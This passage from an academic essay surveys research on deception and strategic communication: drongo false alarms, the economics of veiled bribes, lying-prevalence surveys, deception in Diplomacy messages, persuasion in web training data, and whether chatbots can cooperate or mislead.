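Owren and colleagues' best example is the túngara frog. Males attract females with a whine and sometimes add a "chuck". Females prefer calls with the chuck, and so do females of related species whose males never make it. One organ in the frogs' inner ear is most sensitive at about the chuck's strongest frequency. The males seem to have come to use a sound that female ears already picked up well, and it need not carry any information about the male's quality. Owren and colleagues also suggest that some birds sing many different songs simply to keep listeners from getting used to them. The babblers' renewed response when the alarm changed fits this account well.

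Seyfarth, Cheney and colleagues (2010) replied to earlier versions of the argument in *The central importance of information in studies of animal communication*. They define information as a reduction in the receiver's uncertainty, which is possible whenever a signal predictably accompanies some event. Their main objection, which comes from Searcy and Nowicki, is that influence alone does not explain why receivers have not evolved to ignore the signal. If receivers did ignore it, senders would gain nothing from it.

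Seyfarth and colleagues also cite experiments in which the sound of a call cannot account for the response. Diana monkeys, which live in West African forests, normally give their own leopard alarm when they hear a leopard growl, but not if they have just heard another Diana monkey's leopard alarm from the same place. After an eagle alarm, they respond to the growl as usual. A growl and a leopard alarm sound very different, so the monkeys must be treating them as alike because both are associated with leopards. Seyfarth and colleagues accept that influence may help explain cases like the frogs', but not that it can replace information.

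Some of the disagreement is about words. Stegmann (2013), in *A primer on information and influence in animal communication*, distinguishes several things that biologists mean by information. In one sense, a signal carries information if it lets a receiver predict something. He gives the example of a red deer stag that hears a rival roar. Suppose that the rival is equally likely to be weak or strong, that strong stags roar frequently 80 per cent of the time, and that weak ones do so 5 per cent of the time. After hearing frequent roaring, the stag can lower the probability that his rival is weak from 50 per cent to 6 per cent:

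(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.06

This describes what a stag can predict from the roar. It doesn't imply that the stag reasons consciously or that the roar contains a message.

In 2010, Pau Carazo and Enrique Font proposed a compromise in which senders influence receivers and receivers gain information. This fits the drongo better than either account alone.

The drongo gives false alarm calls because they make babblers flee and leave their food behind. Babblers flee because alarm calls in general predict predators well enough. Owren and colleagues could reply that receivers often keep a weakness because removing it would do them more harm than good. But a babbler that ignored alarms would mainly lose the true warnings, which are valuable only because the calls correlate with predators. This correlation is what Seyfarth and colleagues mean by information.

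### Testing the arms race

Noble tested Krebs and Dawkins's predictions about arms races and "conspiratorial whispers" by letting strategies evolve in the signalling game described earlier, in which only the signaller can tell whether the state is high or low. Each simulated population had 100 members, which inherited rules for when to signal and when to respond. Members that scored better left more offspring, and random mutations altered the rules over 500 generations. Noble varied the payoffs so that the interests of signallers and responders coincided in some runs and conflicted in others.

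In the basic model, stable communication evolved only where both sides gained, so the prediction about conflict went untested. Signal costs fell as interests aligned, but this depended on the receiver's gain. Signals were most costly when the signaller gained a lot and the receiver barely broke even. Sales resistance and exaggeration appeared between partners with unequal gains. Noble's model implies, for example, that chicks should beg more loudly from their fathers, who may not be related to them, than from their mothers.

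Two changes to the model made manipulation possible. First, Noble gave receivers a separate reward for responding easily, as if the same sense also helped them to find food. Signallers could then get receivers to respond against their own interests within the game, and they did it with the signals that carried the largest fitness penalty, as Krebs and Dawkins had predicted. The túngara frog may be a natural example of this bias towards responding. Second, Noble made receivers' rules mutate ten times more slowly than signallers' rules, and some manipulation again evolved.

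In another variant, closer to the drongo's situation, Noble rewarded signallers for every response, whether the state was high or low, and communication almost completely broke down. Receivers either always responded or never did. Making the penalty for signalling five times as large in the low state restored most of the communication, but there is no evidence that a drongo loses more by giving a false alarm than a true one.

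The drongo's situation differs from this variant in two ways that may explain why babblers still listen. In Noble's game the high state occurred half the time, so a receiver could do well by always responding, but predators are much rarer. In the earlier example, where a predator is near at one moment in 500, hiding all the time would be worthwhile only if ignoring a predator were worse than losing 500 meals. Fleeing at each alarm is worthwhile if ignoring a predator is worse than losing four. If it is as bad as losing 20, a babbler should respond to alarms but otherwise keep feeding. A drongo also doesn't always want babblers to flee. It benefits from a false alarm only when one of them has found something worth stealing, and until then it does better if they keep digging.

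## Veiled bribes and other indirect speech

People can choose how openly to say what they want. Suppose a police officer stops a driver for speeding, and the driver would rather bribe the officer than pay the fine. The driver could say, "If you let me go, I'll give you fifty." Or he could ask whether the ticket could be "taken care of here", although the officer might not recognize this as a bribe. If people talked only to exchange information efficiently, the open offer would be better.

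In *The logic of indirect speech*, Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008) argue that a driver who wants to bribe a police officer can do better by hinting, because he doesn't know whether the officer is honest. A corrupt officer can take the hint and the money. An honest one may suspect a bribe but will struggle to prove it, because the driver has plausible deniability and can say he was only asking about the paperwork.

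### When a hint beats an open offer

In this illustration, the fine is 100, the bribe is 50, and an arrest for bribery costs the driver 1,000. A share p of officers take bribes, and for now we assume that honest officers always ignore a hint.

| Driver's choice | Cost with a corrupt officer | Cost with an honest officer | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Offer a bribe openly | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 − 950p |
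| Hint at a bribe | 50 | 100 | 100 − 50p |

An open offer is better than silence only if p is above 900/950, or about 0.95. Even if nine officers in ten take bribes, an open offer costs 145 on average, so the driver would do better to say nothing. A hint is better than silence for any p above zero, because at worst he gets the ticket he would have got anyway.

Real officers may not be so lenient. If an honest officer arrests a driver who hints with probability a, the average cost of hinting becomes

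50p + (1 − p)(100 + 900a)

This is below 100 when

a < p / (18(1 − p))

If half of all officers take bribes, hinting is worth the risk as long as fewer than about one honest officer in 18 responds with an arrest. If only one officer in ten takes bribes, the limit falls to about one in 160. Where most officers are honest, hinting is therefore much riskier than the table suggests.

A hint can also fail because a corrupt officer misses it or isn't sure enough to act. Pinker and colleagues show that if honest and corrupt officers were equally likely to act on a given wording, hinting would never be the best choice. A hint that officers act on half the time has half the expected gain and half the expected loss of an open offer. The driver should therefore make the open offer if it is worth making and otherwise say nothing.

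Hinting therefore makes sense only if honest officers need to be surer than corrupt ones before they act. For example, a corrupt officer might take the money once he is 80 per cent sure that the driver is offering it, while an honest one might want to be 99 per cent sure before making an arrest. The driver should then choose words that leave either officer between 80 and 99 per cent sure.

Honest officers do have reasons to wait. Some innocent drivers also ask whether they can settle a ticket on the spot, so an arrest may fail and expose the officer to a charge of false arrest. If only bribers asked the question, it would not protect them, much as a drongo's false alarms would fail if no alarms were true. But corrupt officers have to worry about sting operations, so the gap between the two kinds of officer may be small in some places.

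### What people choose to say

An older explanation, from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory, is that speakers hint to make a request less of an imposition. If so, people should hint more when they ask for a bigger favour, or ask someone more powerful or less familiar. In *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, Lee and Pinker (2010) tested this prediction against their own theory of the "strategic speaker", who hints when unsure whether the listener will cooperate.

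In their first experiment, 114 people recruited online read short scenarios and picked the wording closest to what the speaker would say. When a new employee needed help with a statistical analysis, only 21 to 34 per cent chose a hint. Even when the employee was asking a senior near-stranger for three hours' work, the most popular choice was an apologetic but direct request. But 91 per cent chose a hint for a sexual proposition, 86 per cent for a threat and 58 per cent for a bribe. Politeness theory does not predict this difference, since participants rated the request for help as at least as imposing as the other three in most respects. Of those three, the bribe produced the weakest preference for hinting, although it was the case for which Pinker and colleagues built their calculation.

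The second experiment tested the calculation more directly. Harvard students imagined driving through a fictional former Soviet republic, where officers in different counties stopped them for speeding. For each county, the students learned what share of officers were honest and how much a bribe, a ticket and an arrest would cost. They then divided 100 points among four wordings, from "I've really learned my lesson" to an open offer of fifty.

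The 23 students whose answers Lee and Pinker analysed preferred vaguer wordings when more officers were honest, and more direct ones when the ticket was relatively expensive. They also thought an honest officer was less likely to arrest a driver for a hint than a corrupt officer was to accept it, as the model requires. They had practised on similar encounters and seen the results, so the experiment shows that people can fit their wording to the risks, but not that most drivers do.

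The exception was that many students still preferred to be fairly vague when every officer was corrupt, even though an open offer was then the sensible choice. Lee and Pinker suggest that an open offer is also emotionally uncomfortable, because it treats someone in authority as a trading partner. They give the example of a magazine writer whose editor had told him to bribe restaurant head waiters for a table. He faced no legal penalty but dreaded the assignment, and resorted to questions such as "Is there any way to shorten my wait?"

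This doesn't explain why people use hints so obvious that they fool nobody. Pinker and colleagues propose that an open statement creates common knowledge, meaning that each person knows what the speaker meant, knows that the other knows it, and so on. If a woman declines a transparent invitation to "see my etchings", the two can carry on as friends because neither has to admit that the other understood the hint. If the proposition had been open, they couldn't easily pretend it hadn't been made.

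Lee and Pinker's third experiment gives this idea some support. Of 31 students, all but one judged that an officer would be 100 per cent certain about an open bribe. For a thinly veiled one, the most common answer was 99 per cent. Lee and Pinker take this one-point difference as evidence that people put open statements in a separate category. However, the questionnaire offered 99 per cent as an option, labelled "virtually certain", which probably encouraged that answer.

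### Understanding an offer and accepting it

The officer has to reason as Grice's stranded motorist did when he worked out that the garage was open. A ticket normally requires no discussion at the roadside, so the officer has to ask why the driver suggests dealing with it "here". If a banknote is sticking out of the driver's wallet, as in Lee and Pinker's scenario, the most likely answer is that he is offering a bribe. The driver chose his words and displayed the banknote so that the officer could work this out.

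Lee and Pinker present the veiled bribe as a problem for theories based on pure cooperation, because the driver wants to stop an honest officer from enforcing the law. This is a fair objection to the idea that speakers and listeners always share their larger goals, but Grice required only a common immediate aim. He also expected listeners to find implicatures in remarks that seem to break his maxims. The driver cooperates enough for an officer to work out what he means, even if the officer is honest and wants the opposite outcome.

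Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, distinguish comprehension from acceptance. Speakers want to be understood and to influence what listeners think or do, but a listener can understand a message without accepting it. Sperber and colleagues argue that people have evolved mechanisms for epistemic vigilance because a false message sometimes suits the speaker better than a true one. These mechanisms check whether the speaker is competent and honest and whether the message fits what the listener already believes.

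On this view, vigilance makes trust possible. Sperber and colleagues compare conversation to walking down a crowded street. People walk close to strangers without fear, but they keep an eye on where others are going, usually without noticing. They pay more attention when someone behaves oddly.

The main objection is that people seem to believe what they hear first and question it only afterwards. In experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, participants read supposed translations of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then saw whether each was true or false. If something distracted them at that moment, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care whether a Monishna was a star. In 2005, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran similar experiments with statements that would matter to a listener if they were false,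 such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared. This shows that people do not believe everything by default, but not that they are always on guard.

In *Truthfully Misleading*, Reboul (2021) argues that implicatures can help a dishonest speaker get past these checks. Suppose a parent asks whether Peter has finished his homework, and his sister, who knows he has, replies that he has done "some exercises". The parent will probably conclude that he hasn't finished. The sister has said nothing false, and if the parent finds out, she can claim that the parent misunderstood her or that she didn't know Peter had done the rest. Reboul adds that people tend to favour their own inferences over information from others, so they may be slow to doubt a conclusion they drew themselves.

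However, a suspicious listener can reject an implicature more easily than any other part of a message. As the café example showed, a listener who doubts that a speaker is cooperating has less reason to infer anything beyond her literal words. Implicit meaning should therefore be most useful against someone who already trusts the speaker. But with a veiled bribe, an honest officer may be fully on guard and still understand the offer perfectly, in which case the hint mainly protects the driver from punishment.

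### Did language evolve to manipulate?

The veiled bribe is one selfish use of language, but *Why Talk?* (Scott-Phillips, 2006) argues more broadly that speakers must benefit directly from talking. If information is valuable, someone who only listened would learn from others while giving nothing away. Yet people compete to speak, and they condemn liars but not quiet listeners. Someone who says "Make me a cup of tea" is trying to use another person's body for their own purposes, which fits Dawkins and Krebs's account of animal signals.

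Scott-Phillips also points out that the human vocal tract has changed a great deal since our last common ancestor with other primates, while our ears have changed little. Evolution might have favoured speaking over listening, but the ears might also have been good enough already. A computer simulation by James Hurford provides more evidence. When success in speaking determined which agents reproduced, their languages had few synonyms but allowed words with several meanings, as real languages do. When success in understanding determined it, the pattern reversed.

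The main objection in *Deception as a Derived Function of Language*, which Searcy and Nowicki raised about animal signals, is that listeners who gained nothing would stop listening. This counts against the claim, which Oesch attributes to Scott-Phillips, that language evolved mainly for deception. But *Why Talk?* makes the weaker claim that speech is a selfish act that also happens to benefit the listener. That is compatible with mostly honest speech, because many speakers get what they want by telling the truth.

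Oesch argues that language evolved mainly for social bonding. He cites evidence that self-serving lies are uncommon before age four, and that many later lies are kind. In one experiment, children photographed an adult who had an unattractive mark on their face. Most children said the adult looked fine, then told someone else that this wasn't true.

Oesch acknowledges the objection that language probably did not evolve for just one purpose, because it is useful for so many. He replies that usefulness today does not show what natural selection favoured in the past. This is correct, but it also weakens his own evidence, since the behaviour of modern children does not show this either. Counting lies would also miss the driver's question and the sister's reply about the homework, because neither is literally false.

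Reboul's *Why language really is not a communication system* (2015) rejects the assumption, shared by cooperative and manipulative theories, that language began as a means of communication. Language lets people talk about things that are not present, which makes lying easy, and Reboul doubts that such a system could have started that way. Reboul proposes that language began as a tool for thinking and was only later used to communicate. Even if this is right, listeners would still have needed a reason to trust speakers once people began to talk.

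Reputation is one possible reason. In 2023, Christophe Heintz and Thom Scott-Phillips linked the freedom of human communication to partner choice, the ability to choose whom to cooperate with. A speaker who misleads others may lose future partners. But reputations suffer only if listeners discover the deception and can report it convincingly. The driver may never meet the officer again, and a hint is harder to report than an open offer.

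Hints may give less protection from gossip than Lee and Pinker expected. They predicted that people would become less certain about a speaker's meaning as a story passed from one person to another. For a veiled sexual proposition, participants instead thought that a friend who heard about it afterwards would be more certain of the man's intentions than the woman herself.

### Strategic answers in court

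In a courtroom, each side knows that the other is an opponent. In *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, Zheng, Li and Beaver (2026) tested whether people and language models could tell which answers help a witness under cross-examination. They collected 3,325 question-and-answer pairs from three American trials, those of the West Memphis Three, O.J. Simpson and two Enron executives. A journalist and two linguistics students were paid to rate about 800 turns.

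The annotators judged whether each answer helped the witness's side, hurt it, made no difference or failed to address the question. They also noted contradictions and breaches of the maxims of Relation, Manner and Quality, with Quantity counted under Quality. Zheng and colleagues turned these ratings into a benefit score, a penalty score and a running balance. A helpful answer starts at 1 and a harmful one at −1. Being vague or evasive reduces the value of a helpful answer but can soften the effect of a harmful admission.

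Richard Ofshe testified for the defence as an expert on police coercion. The prosecutor asked how many states and courts had refused to accept him as an expert. Ofshe replied that no state had ever done so, which helped the defence. When the prosecutor asked again about courts, Ofshe said that in "one case" a court had rejected a line of testimony related to his own. This admission hurt the defence, although his careful wording limited the damage.

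Even under cross-examination, witnesses followed the maxims much more often than they broke them. A witness who wants the jury to believe him has reason to sound cooperative, whatever he thinks of the lawyer. Breaches were even rarer when a lawyer questioned a friendly witness, but Zheng and colleagues had only one such witness for comparison.

They then gave the annotators' instructions to six pairs of model versions. One version in each pair was set up or trained to reason at length before answering. In the table below, 1 means perfect agreement. The first four rows are corrected for chance agreement, and the last three are rank correlations.

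| Judgement | Agreement among people | Models' average agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of Relation | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Breach of Manner | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Breach of Quality | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Whether the answer helped or hurt | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Benefit score | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Penalty score | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Running balance | 0.83 | 0.27 |

The models recognised evasive answers about as well as people did, but they were poor at judging whether an evasive answer had helped the witness. The high scores for breaches are less impressive than they look, because breaches were rare and a model could usually be right by reporting none. The two columns are also not exactly comparable, because the annotators' agreement was measured on a single cross-examination that all three rated, while the models' figures cover all three trials.

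Larger models judged the effects of answers better than smaller ones did. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and many were small even then, so current models may do considerably better. Reasoning at length did not generally help, and it lowered agreement on the penalty score by about 0.10. One model first suggested that Ofshe's admission was harmful, went back and forth several times, noted that he was "controlling the damage", and finally classed the answer as helpful.

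## How often people help, persuade and lie in recorded language

To learn how often people help, persuade and lie, researchers have filmed families cooking, asked people how many lies they told in a day, collected private messages from a game in which players betray one another, and sorted huge numbers of web pages by purpose. The results vary widely, partly because people behave differently in these settings and partly because the researchers counted different things.

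### Small requests at home

People usually help with small requests, such as passing a knife to someone at a stove. In *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale*, Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens, using video of 363 people in eight language communities on five continents, including speakers of Siwu in Ghana, Lao in Laos and Italian in Italy. The researchers gave the participants no task and mostly stayed away during the recordings.

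In 41 hours of footage, Rossi and colleagues found 1,100 occasions on which one person sought immediate help, or about one every 2.3 minutes. People sought help by asking or by visibly struggling, for example to reach a light switch. Requests came every 1.7 minutes on average when people were cooking or doing other tasks together, and every 7.7 minutes when they were only talking.

People granted 752 requests, or 79 per cent of those they granted, refused or ignored. They refused 90 (9 per cent) and ignored 108 (11 per cent). Whether they were relatives made no clear difference. Speakers of Murrinhpatha, in northern Australia, ignored more requests than average, possibly to cope with persistent demands, but they usually helped and rarely refused outright.

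A bare "no" was uncommon everywhere. In 63 per cent of refusals, people gave only a reason, such as "I'm busy", and left the listener to infer the refusal.

All this fits Grice's comparison of talk to two people mending a car. But the requests took very little effort to grant, and they came from relatives, friends and neighbours, who would soon be able to return the favour. Rossi and colleagues left out conversations between strangers, service encounters and work meetings, where people may be less obliging.

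### Lies in everyday life

Researchers usually study how often people lie by asking them, because observers can't reliably detect lies. *The Prevalence of Lying in America* (Serota, Levine and Boster, 2010) reports an online survey of 1,000 American adults, in which the questions about lying came between questions about cat litter and water softeners. The survey defined a lie as any intentional attempt to mislead someone, including a true statement that leaves out a few essential details. By this definition, Peter's sister lies if she tells her parent that he has done "some exercises" when she knows he has finished his homework and means to mislead.

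People in the survey reported telling an average of 1.65 lies in the past 24 hours. This agrees with the best-known earlier figures, from *Lying in Everyday Life* (DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues, 1996), in which 77 students recorded about two lies a day in diaries and 70 other participants recorded about one. But few people were near the average. Sixty per cent said they had told no lies, while 5 per cent told half of all the lies, with one person reporting 53.

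Later surveys found a similar imbalance. *A few prolific liars in Japan* reports a higher average in its sample, as is common among students. *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars* is also based on answers about the previous 24 hours.

| Survey | Average number of lies | People who told none | Share told by the most prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serota and colleagues | 1.65 | 60% | 5% of people told half |
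| *A few prolific liars in Japan* | 2.96 | 37% | 11% of people told 59% |
| *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars* | 1.61 | 39% | Six people told 38.5% |

A survey of a single day can't show whether someone who lied often that day usually does. HealthDay, a medical news service, describes a study in which about 630 people kept journals of their lies for three months. They recorded more than 116,000 lies, or about two per person per day. Three-quarters of the participants consistently told between none and two a day, while about 6 per cent averaged more than six. Much of the imbalance therefore comes from lasting differences between people. Lies made up about 7 per cent of the participants' communication, and almost nine in ten were white lies.

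*From vulnerability to duplicity* gives more recent figures that also separate minor lies from serious ones. Participants reported an average of 2.89 white lies and 0.69 big lies a day.

People may misreport how often they lie, either deliberately or because they forget. Serota and Levine (2014) cite research by Halevy, Shalvi and Verschuere in which people's reports of their own lying correlated with other measures of it. But in *From vulnerability to duplicity*, the correlation between reported big lies and actual cheating in a word puzzle was only 0.15. Self-reports therefore seem good enough to show that some people lie more than others, but the exact rates are less reliable.

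How often people lie also depends on what they have to gain. *Contextual considerations for deception production and detection in forensic interviews* notes that most people lie when honesty is a problem for them or when a lie would bring a significant personal gain. Serota and colleagues, for example, cite an estimate that candidates tell actual lies in 28 to 75 per cent of job interviews. The range is wide because lying is hard to separate from making a good impression.

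Internet dating gives people a similar incentive. According to *Deception as a Derived Function of Language*, about 90 per cent of men and 75 per cent of women in one American study were dishonest about at least one physical characteristic in their profiles, usually by a small amount. These figures can't be compared directly with the 7 per cent from the journals, because a man who adds two centimetres to his height counts as dishonest even if the rest of his profile is accurate.

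### Negotiation and argument

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate in private and then all move their armies and fleets at the same time. The players need allies to win, but their messages are cheap talk, meaning that players give up nothing by sending them and don't have to keep the promises they make.

In 2020, Denis Peskov and colleagues published 17,289 messages from twelve games. Senders marked whether each message was truthful, and recipients marked whether they believed it. *UNIDECOR* (2023), which combines several collections of honest and deceptive language, notes that the recipients' judgements distinguish this collection from the others. Many of the others can't show how common lying is, because researchers built them to contain lies. In Miami University's collection, for example, half of the 320 statements are false because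 each of the 80 speakers had to tell two truths and two lies.

The Diplomacy players marked roughly 5 to 8 per cent of their messages as lies, depending on the part of the collection counted. The share varies much more with the kind of lie and the kind of message. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) counted only deception about moves in the game, which occurred in fewer than 1.7 per cent of messages. Of the 344 messages in which experts had annotated the terms of a negotiation, 59 (17 per cent) contained a lie. Those messages were not a random sample, but players unsurprisingly lied more when making deals than when chatting.

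Recipients were poor at spotting lies. Peskov and colleagues' best classifier, which used the conversation and the balance of power between the players, did nearly as well as the recipients. Accuracy is a misleading measure here, because a program that called every message truthful would be right more than 90% of the time while catching no lies.

The players' own labels have limits too, because a count based on them can miss functional deception, which does not depend on what the sender intended. In an example from *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Germany asks France to keep the region of Burgundy clear. France replies, "Yes, we can do that", marks the message as truthful, and then moves into Burgundy. The player may have meant it and changed their mind, but the promise was still functional deception if Germany left its border undefended because of it.

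People also argue to persuade without needing to lie. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, users post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. In *Winning Arguments* (2016), Chenhao Tan and colleagues compared similar replies to the same post, one of which had won a delta. Successful replies tended to use different content words from the original post, which suggests that they brought in new points. Replying early and having some back-and-forth with the original poster also helped. But a delta records only that someone was persuaded, so the data don't distinguish good arguments from bad ones that worked.

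Other researchers label the persuasive wording itself. In the PersuasionForGood collection, one person tries to get another to donate to charity. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) describes the collection's ten strategies, of which seven are kinds of appeal and three are questions that build rapport or help the persuader tailor the message. A moving story about a hungry child gets the same label whether it is true or invented. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024) draws on this collection and on others with labels for propaganda techniques, logical fallacies and clickbait. None of these labels means the text is a lie, since even a clickbait headline can be true.

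### What web pages contain

Language models learn mainly from web pages, usually taken from Common Crawl. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts this archive at more than 300 billion pages, with three to five billion added every month. Researchers describe these collections by sorting samples into registers such as news, instructions and advertising.

For *Exploring the composition of the searchable web*, Biber, Egbert and Davies had people classify 48,571 web pages. They drew the pages at random from those they found in 2012 by searching Google for very common phrases such as "is not the", which should favour no particular subject. Four paid raters read each page and answered questions about it, including whether its main purpose was to recount events, explain something, express an opinion or sell. Biber and colleagues assigned a page to a register if at least three raters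 agreed, and treated most of the pages on which the raters were split as possible hybrids.

In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to label the registers in a far larger English collection made for training language models. They counted the text in each register in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The table gives each register's share of the sum of these counts, about 2.8 trillion tokens. The shares are approximate because a page can have several labels or none.

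| Register | Share of pages (Biber and colleagues) | Share of labelled text (Myntti and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative, including news | 31% | 19% |
| Information | 14.5% | 24% |
| Opinion | 11% | 15% |
| Advertising and other persuasive description | 1.6% | 15% |
| Discussion, instructions, speech and lyrics | about 11% | 16% |
| More than one purpose | 29% | not separated |
| Machine translation | not separated | 11% |

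In Myntti and colleagues' collection, discussion forums make up about 11 per cent of the labelled text, while instructions such as recipes make up only about 3.5 per cent.

The largest disagreement is over advertising, which is nine times as common in the second collection. Biber and colleagues say they found so little because search engines don't index pop-up advertisements, their software removed the ones beside the main text, and they excluded pages with fewer than 75 words. The way they combined the raters' judgements also matters. A page that describes a hotel to fill its rooms both informs and persuades, and raters often disagreed about the main purpose of such pages.

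The share of pages counted as informational persuasion depends on how many of the four raters must agree. All four chose that label for only 216 pages, or 0.4 per cent of the sample. Counting pages with at least three votes raises the share to 1.6 per cent. Another 4,506 pages received a single vote, and including every page with at least one vote raises the share to more than 10 per cent.

Developers then change the mixture by filtering it. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes how simple rules and the removal of duplicates reduced a pool of 1.6 trillion tokens to 200 billion. Wettig and colleagues also found that filters meant to select high-quality pages change the balance of subjects and formats. The composition of the web is therefore only a rough guide to what a particular model was trained on, especially when its developer keeps the training data private.

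Wettig and colleagues sorted their pages into 24 formats, and persuasion appears in many of them. Some formats are plainly commercial, such as product pages and a category for spam and advertisements. But a company's press release or a customer's review may also be meant to sell something, and Wettig and colleagues note that an organisation's "about" page may contain self-promotion. Counting only the plainly commercial formats would miss the persuasion in these others, but many reviews and press releases simply inform, so counting all of them would include too much.

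Newer work describes training text in more detail but doesn't measure its honesty. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, scored about 13 million passages from Dolma, an open training collection of 3 trillion tokens, on features such as conflict, emotion and cause and effect. They found that these features were spread unevenly across sources, topics and formats. They deliberately took three-quarters of the passages from text that a classifier had identified as narrative, so their sample can't show how common stories are. None of their features concern truth or persuasion, so a customer's story about losing ten kilos on a diet could score highly whether or not it was true.

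None of these studies estimates how much of a training collection is deceptive.

### What written text leaves out

Most everyday help never becomes text. Rossi and colleagues found that, in most of their languages, people usually granted a request without saying anything, whereas they put 73 of 75 refusals into words. A transcript would therefore make people seem less helpful than they were. If a third of those who helped also said something, the transcript would contain about 250 spoken agreements and 88 spoken refusals, so one spoken answer in four would be a refusal. With silent help included, people refused only about one in nine of the requests they answered. Hardly any such conversations reach the web, even as transcripts.

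Web pages also tend to address strangers, but it is unclear whether this makes them less honest. Dating profiles suggest it might, since their writers have something to gain and have not yet met their readers. However, people surveyed by Serota and colleagues reported more lies to family and friends than to strangers, though they may have talked to family and friends more. Serota and colleagues also cite a study of 28 students who lied at the highest rate on the telephone and at the lowest rate in email. None of these findings shows how honest an average web page is, because public writing differs from email in its readers and purposes.

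A third difficulty is that lies in ordinary text are rarely labeled. A fake hotel review looks like an honest one, and whether its author lied depends on what they knew, which usually isn't on the page. Later text sometimes exposes a lie, as when a newspaper reports that a company invented its reviews. More often, a model trained on both kinds of review gets no indication of which are fake.

### Lies and strategic wording

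Suppose the owner of the flat near the nightclub writes a listing of ten true sentences, each chosen to attract buyers. A register classifier would probably label the whole page persuasive. Under Serota and colleagues' definition, the owner may have told one lie by leaving out the nightclub. Under Dawkins and Krebs's 1978 biological definition, the whole listing is manipulation if it brings in an offer.

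The same gap appeared in the courtroom transcripts, where many of the vague and evasive answers were not lies. Strategic wording should be more common than lying wherever a lie could be exposed, because a speaker can often get much of the benefit of a lie by choosing which truths to mention.

This is one reason these studies don't yield a single percentage for manipulation. Another is that they measure different quantities, which can't be meaningfully averaged: lies per person per day, the share of messages that senders marked as lies, the share of dating profiles with at least one falsehood, and the share of pages with a commercial purpose.

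Even an estimate limited to false statements would be very uncertain. The formula for a mixture of registers gives

P(false) = Σ P(register) × P(false | register)

Advertising makes up 1.6 per cent of Biber and colleagues' sample and 15 per cent of Myntti and colleagues' collection. Nobody knows what proportion of advertising sentences are false. If it is between 1 and 20 per cent, false advertising would make up between 0.016 and 3 per cent of the whole, nearly a two-hundredfold range. Neither figure would include advertisements that mislead by omission, such as a listing that doesn't mention a nearby nightclub.

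## Whether a chatbot can cooperate or manipulate

John has recently started going out with Mary. He asks whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend, Valentino, this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. John will probably conclude that she hasn't seen him.

The linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay used this story in 1981 to study what people mean by the word "lie". hellog (2016), a blog on the history of English, quotes their main result. The speaker's belief that the statement was false mattered most, followed by the intention to deceive, and then by whether the statement was actually false. Of these three, Mary's answer has only the intention to deceive.

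Suppose a customer asks a letting agency's chatbot whether there is a nightclub near a flat, and it replies that most of the neighbours are retired. This is also true, but there is a nightclub on the corner. To judge the chatbot as Coleman and Kay's participants judged Mary, we would need to know what, if anything, it believes and intends.

### The argument that chatbots cannot cooperate

Some philosophers doubt that the chatbot's reply has a meaning, because they think words get their meaning from a speaker's intention to communicate. Stone and Stojnić (2026) disagree in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. They imagine a doctor who means to text his child "Don't forget the test at 4pm" but sends the message to a nurse by mistake. If the nurse carries out a test at four, she can fairly say that she was following instructions, although the doctor didn't intend to give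 her any. Stone and Stojnić think chatbots probably lack communicative intentions too, because preference training scores whole texts and need not consistently favour those that convey a particular fact. Even without such an intention behind it, the sentence about the neighbours can still be true.

Cooperation requires more of a speaker than meaningful sentences. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that language models cannot provide it:

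1. A cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect".
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. They are therefore incapable of cooperative speech.
4. To assert something, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
5. That ability requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. Present-day language models therefore cannot assert anything.

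Discursive respect is a disposition to give a conversational partner's goal its proper weight when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. It doesn't require admiration. Almotahari takes the idea from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who observed that a boxer respects an opponent's left hook by taking it into account. A letting agent with discursive respect would realise that the customer wants to sleep at night, and would mention the nightclub. Premise 1 is close to Grice's view, since a speaker who follows his maxims serves the listener's goal.

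Almotahari supports premise 2 by arguing that if a chatbot had discursive respect for its user, the user would owe it respect in return. In a joint activity that depends on cooperation, someone who benefits from a partner's respect without returning it is not doing their share. But a user who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is answering owes it nothing, whereas a person who walks away while someone is speaking owes them an apology. Almotahari infers that the chatbot has no discursive respect for the user. He thinks a likely reason is that disrespect cannot harm a chatbot, whereas it can harm a person by making them feel small.

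The later premises answer an objection from Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, who ask why an airport announcement would be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, given that passengers learn the same thing. Almotahari replies that passengers learn it in a different way. The employee gives her word, and passengers would have less reason to believe her if they found out that she didn't care what they needed to know. He compares a computer's output, which can be reliable without any such concern, to the signals of macaques. On this view, a chatbot's answers are more like a drongo's calls than like Mary's reply.

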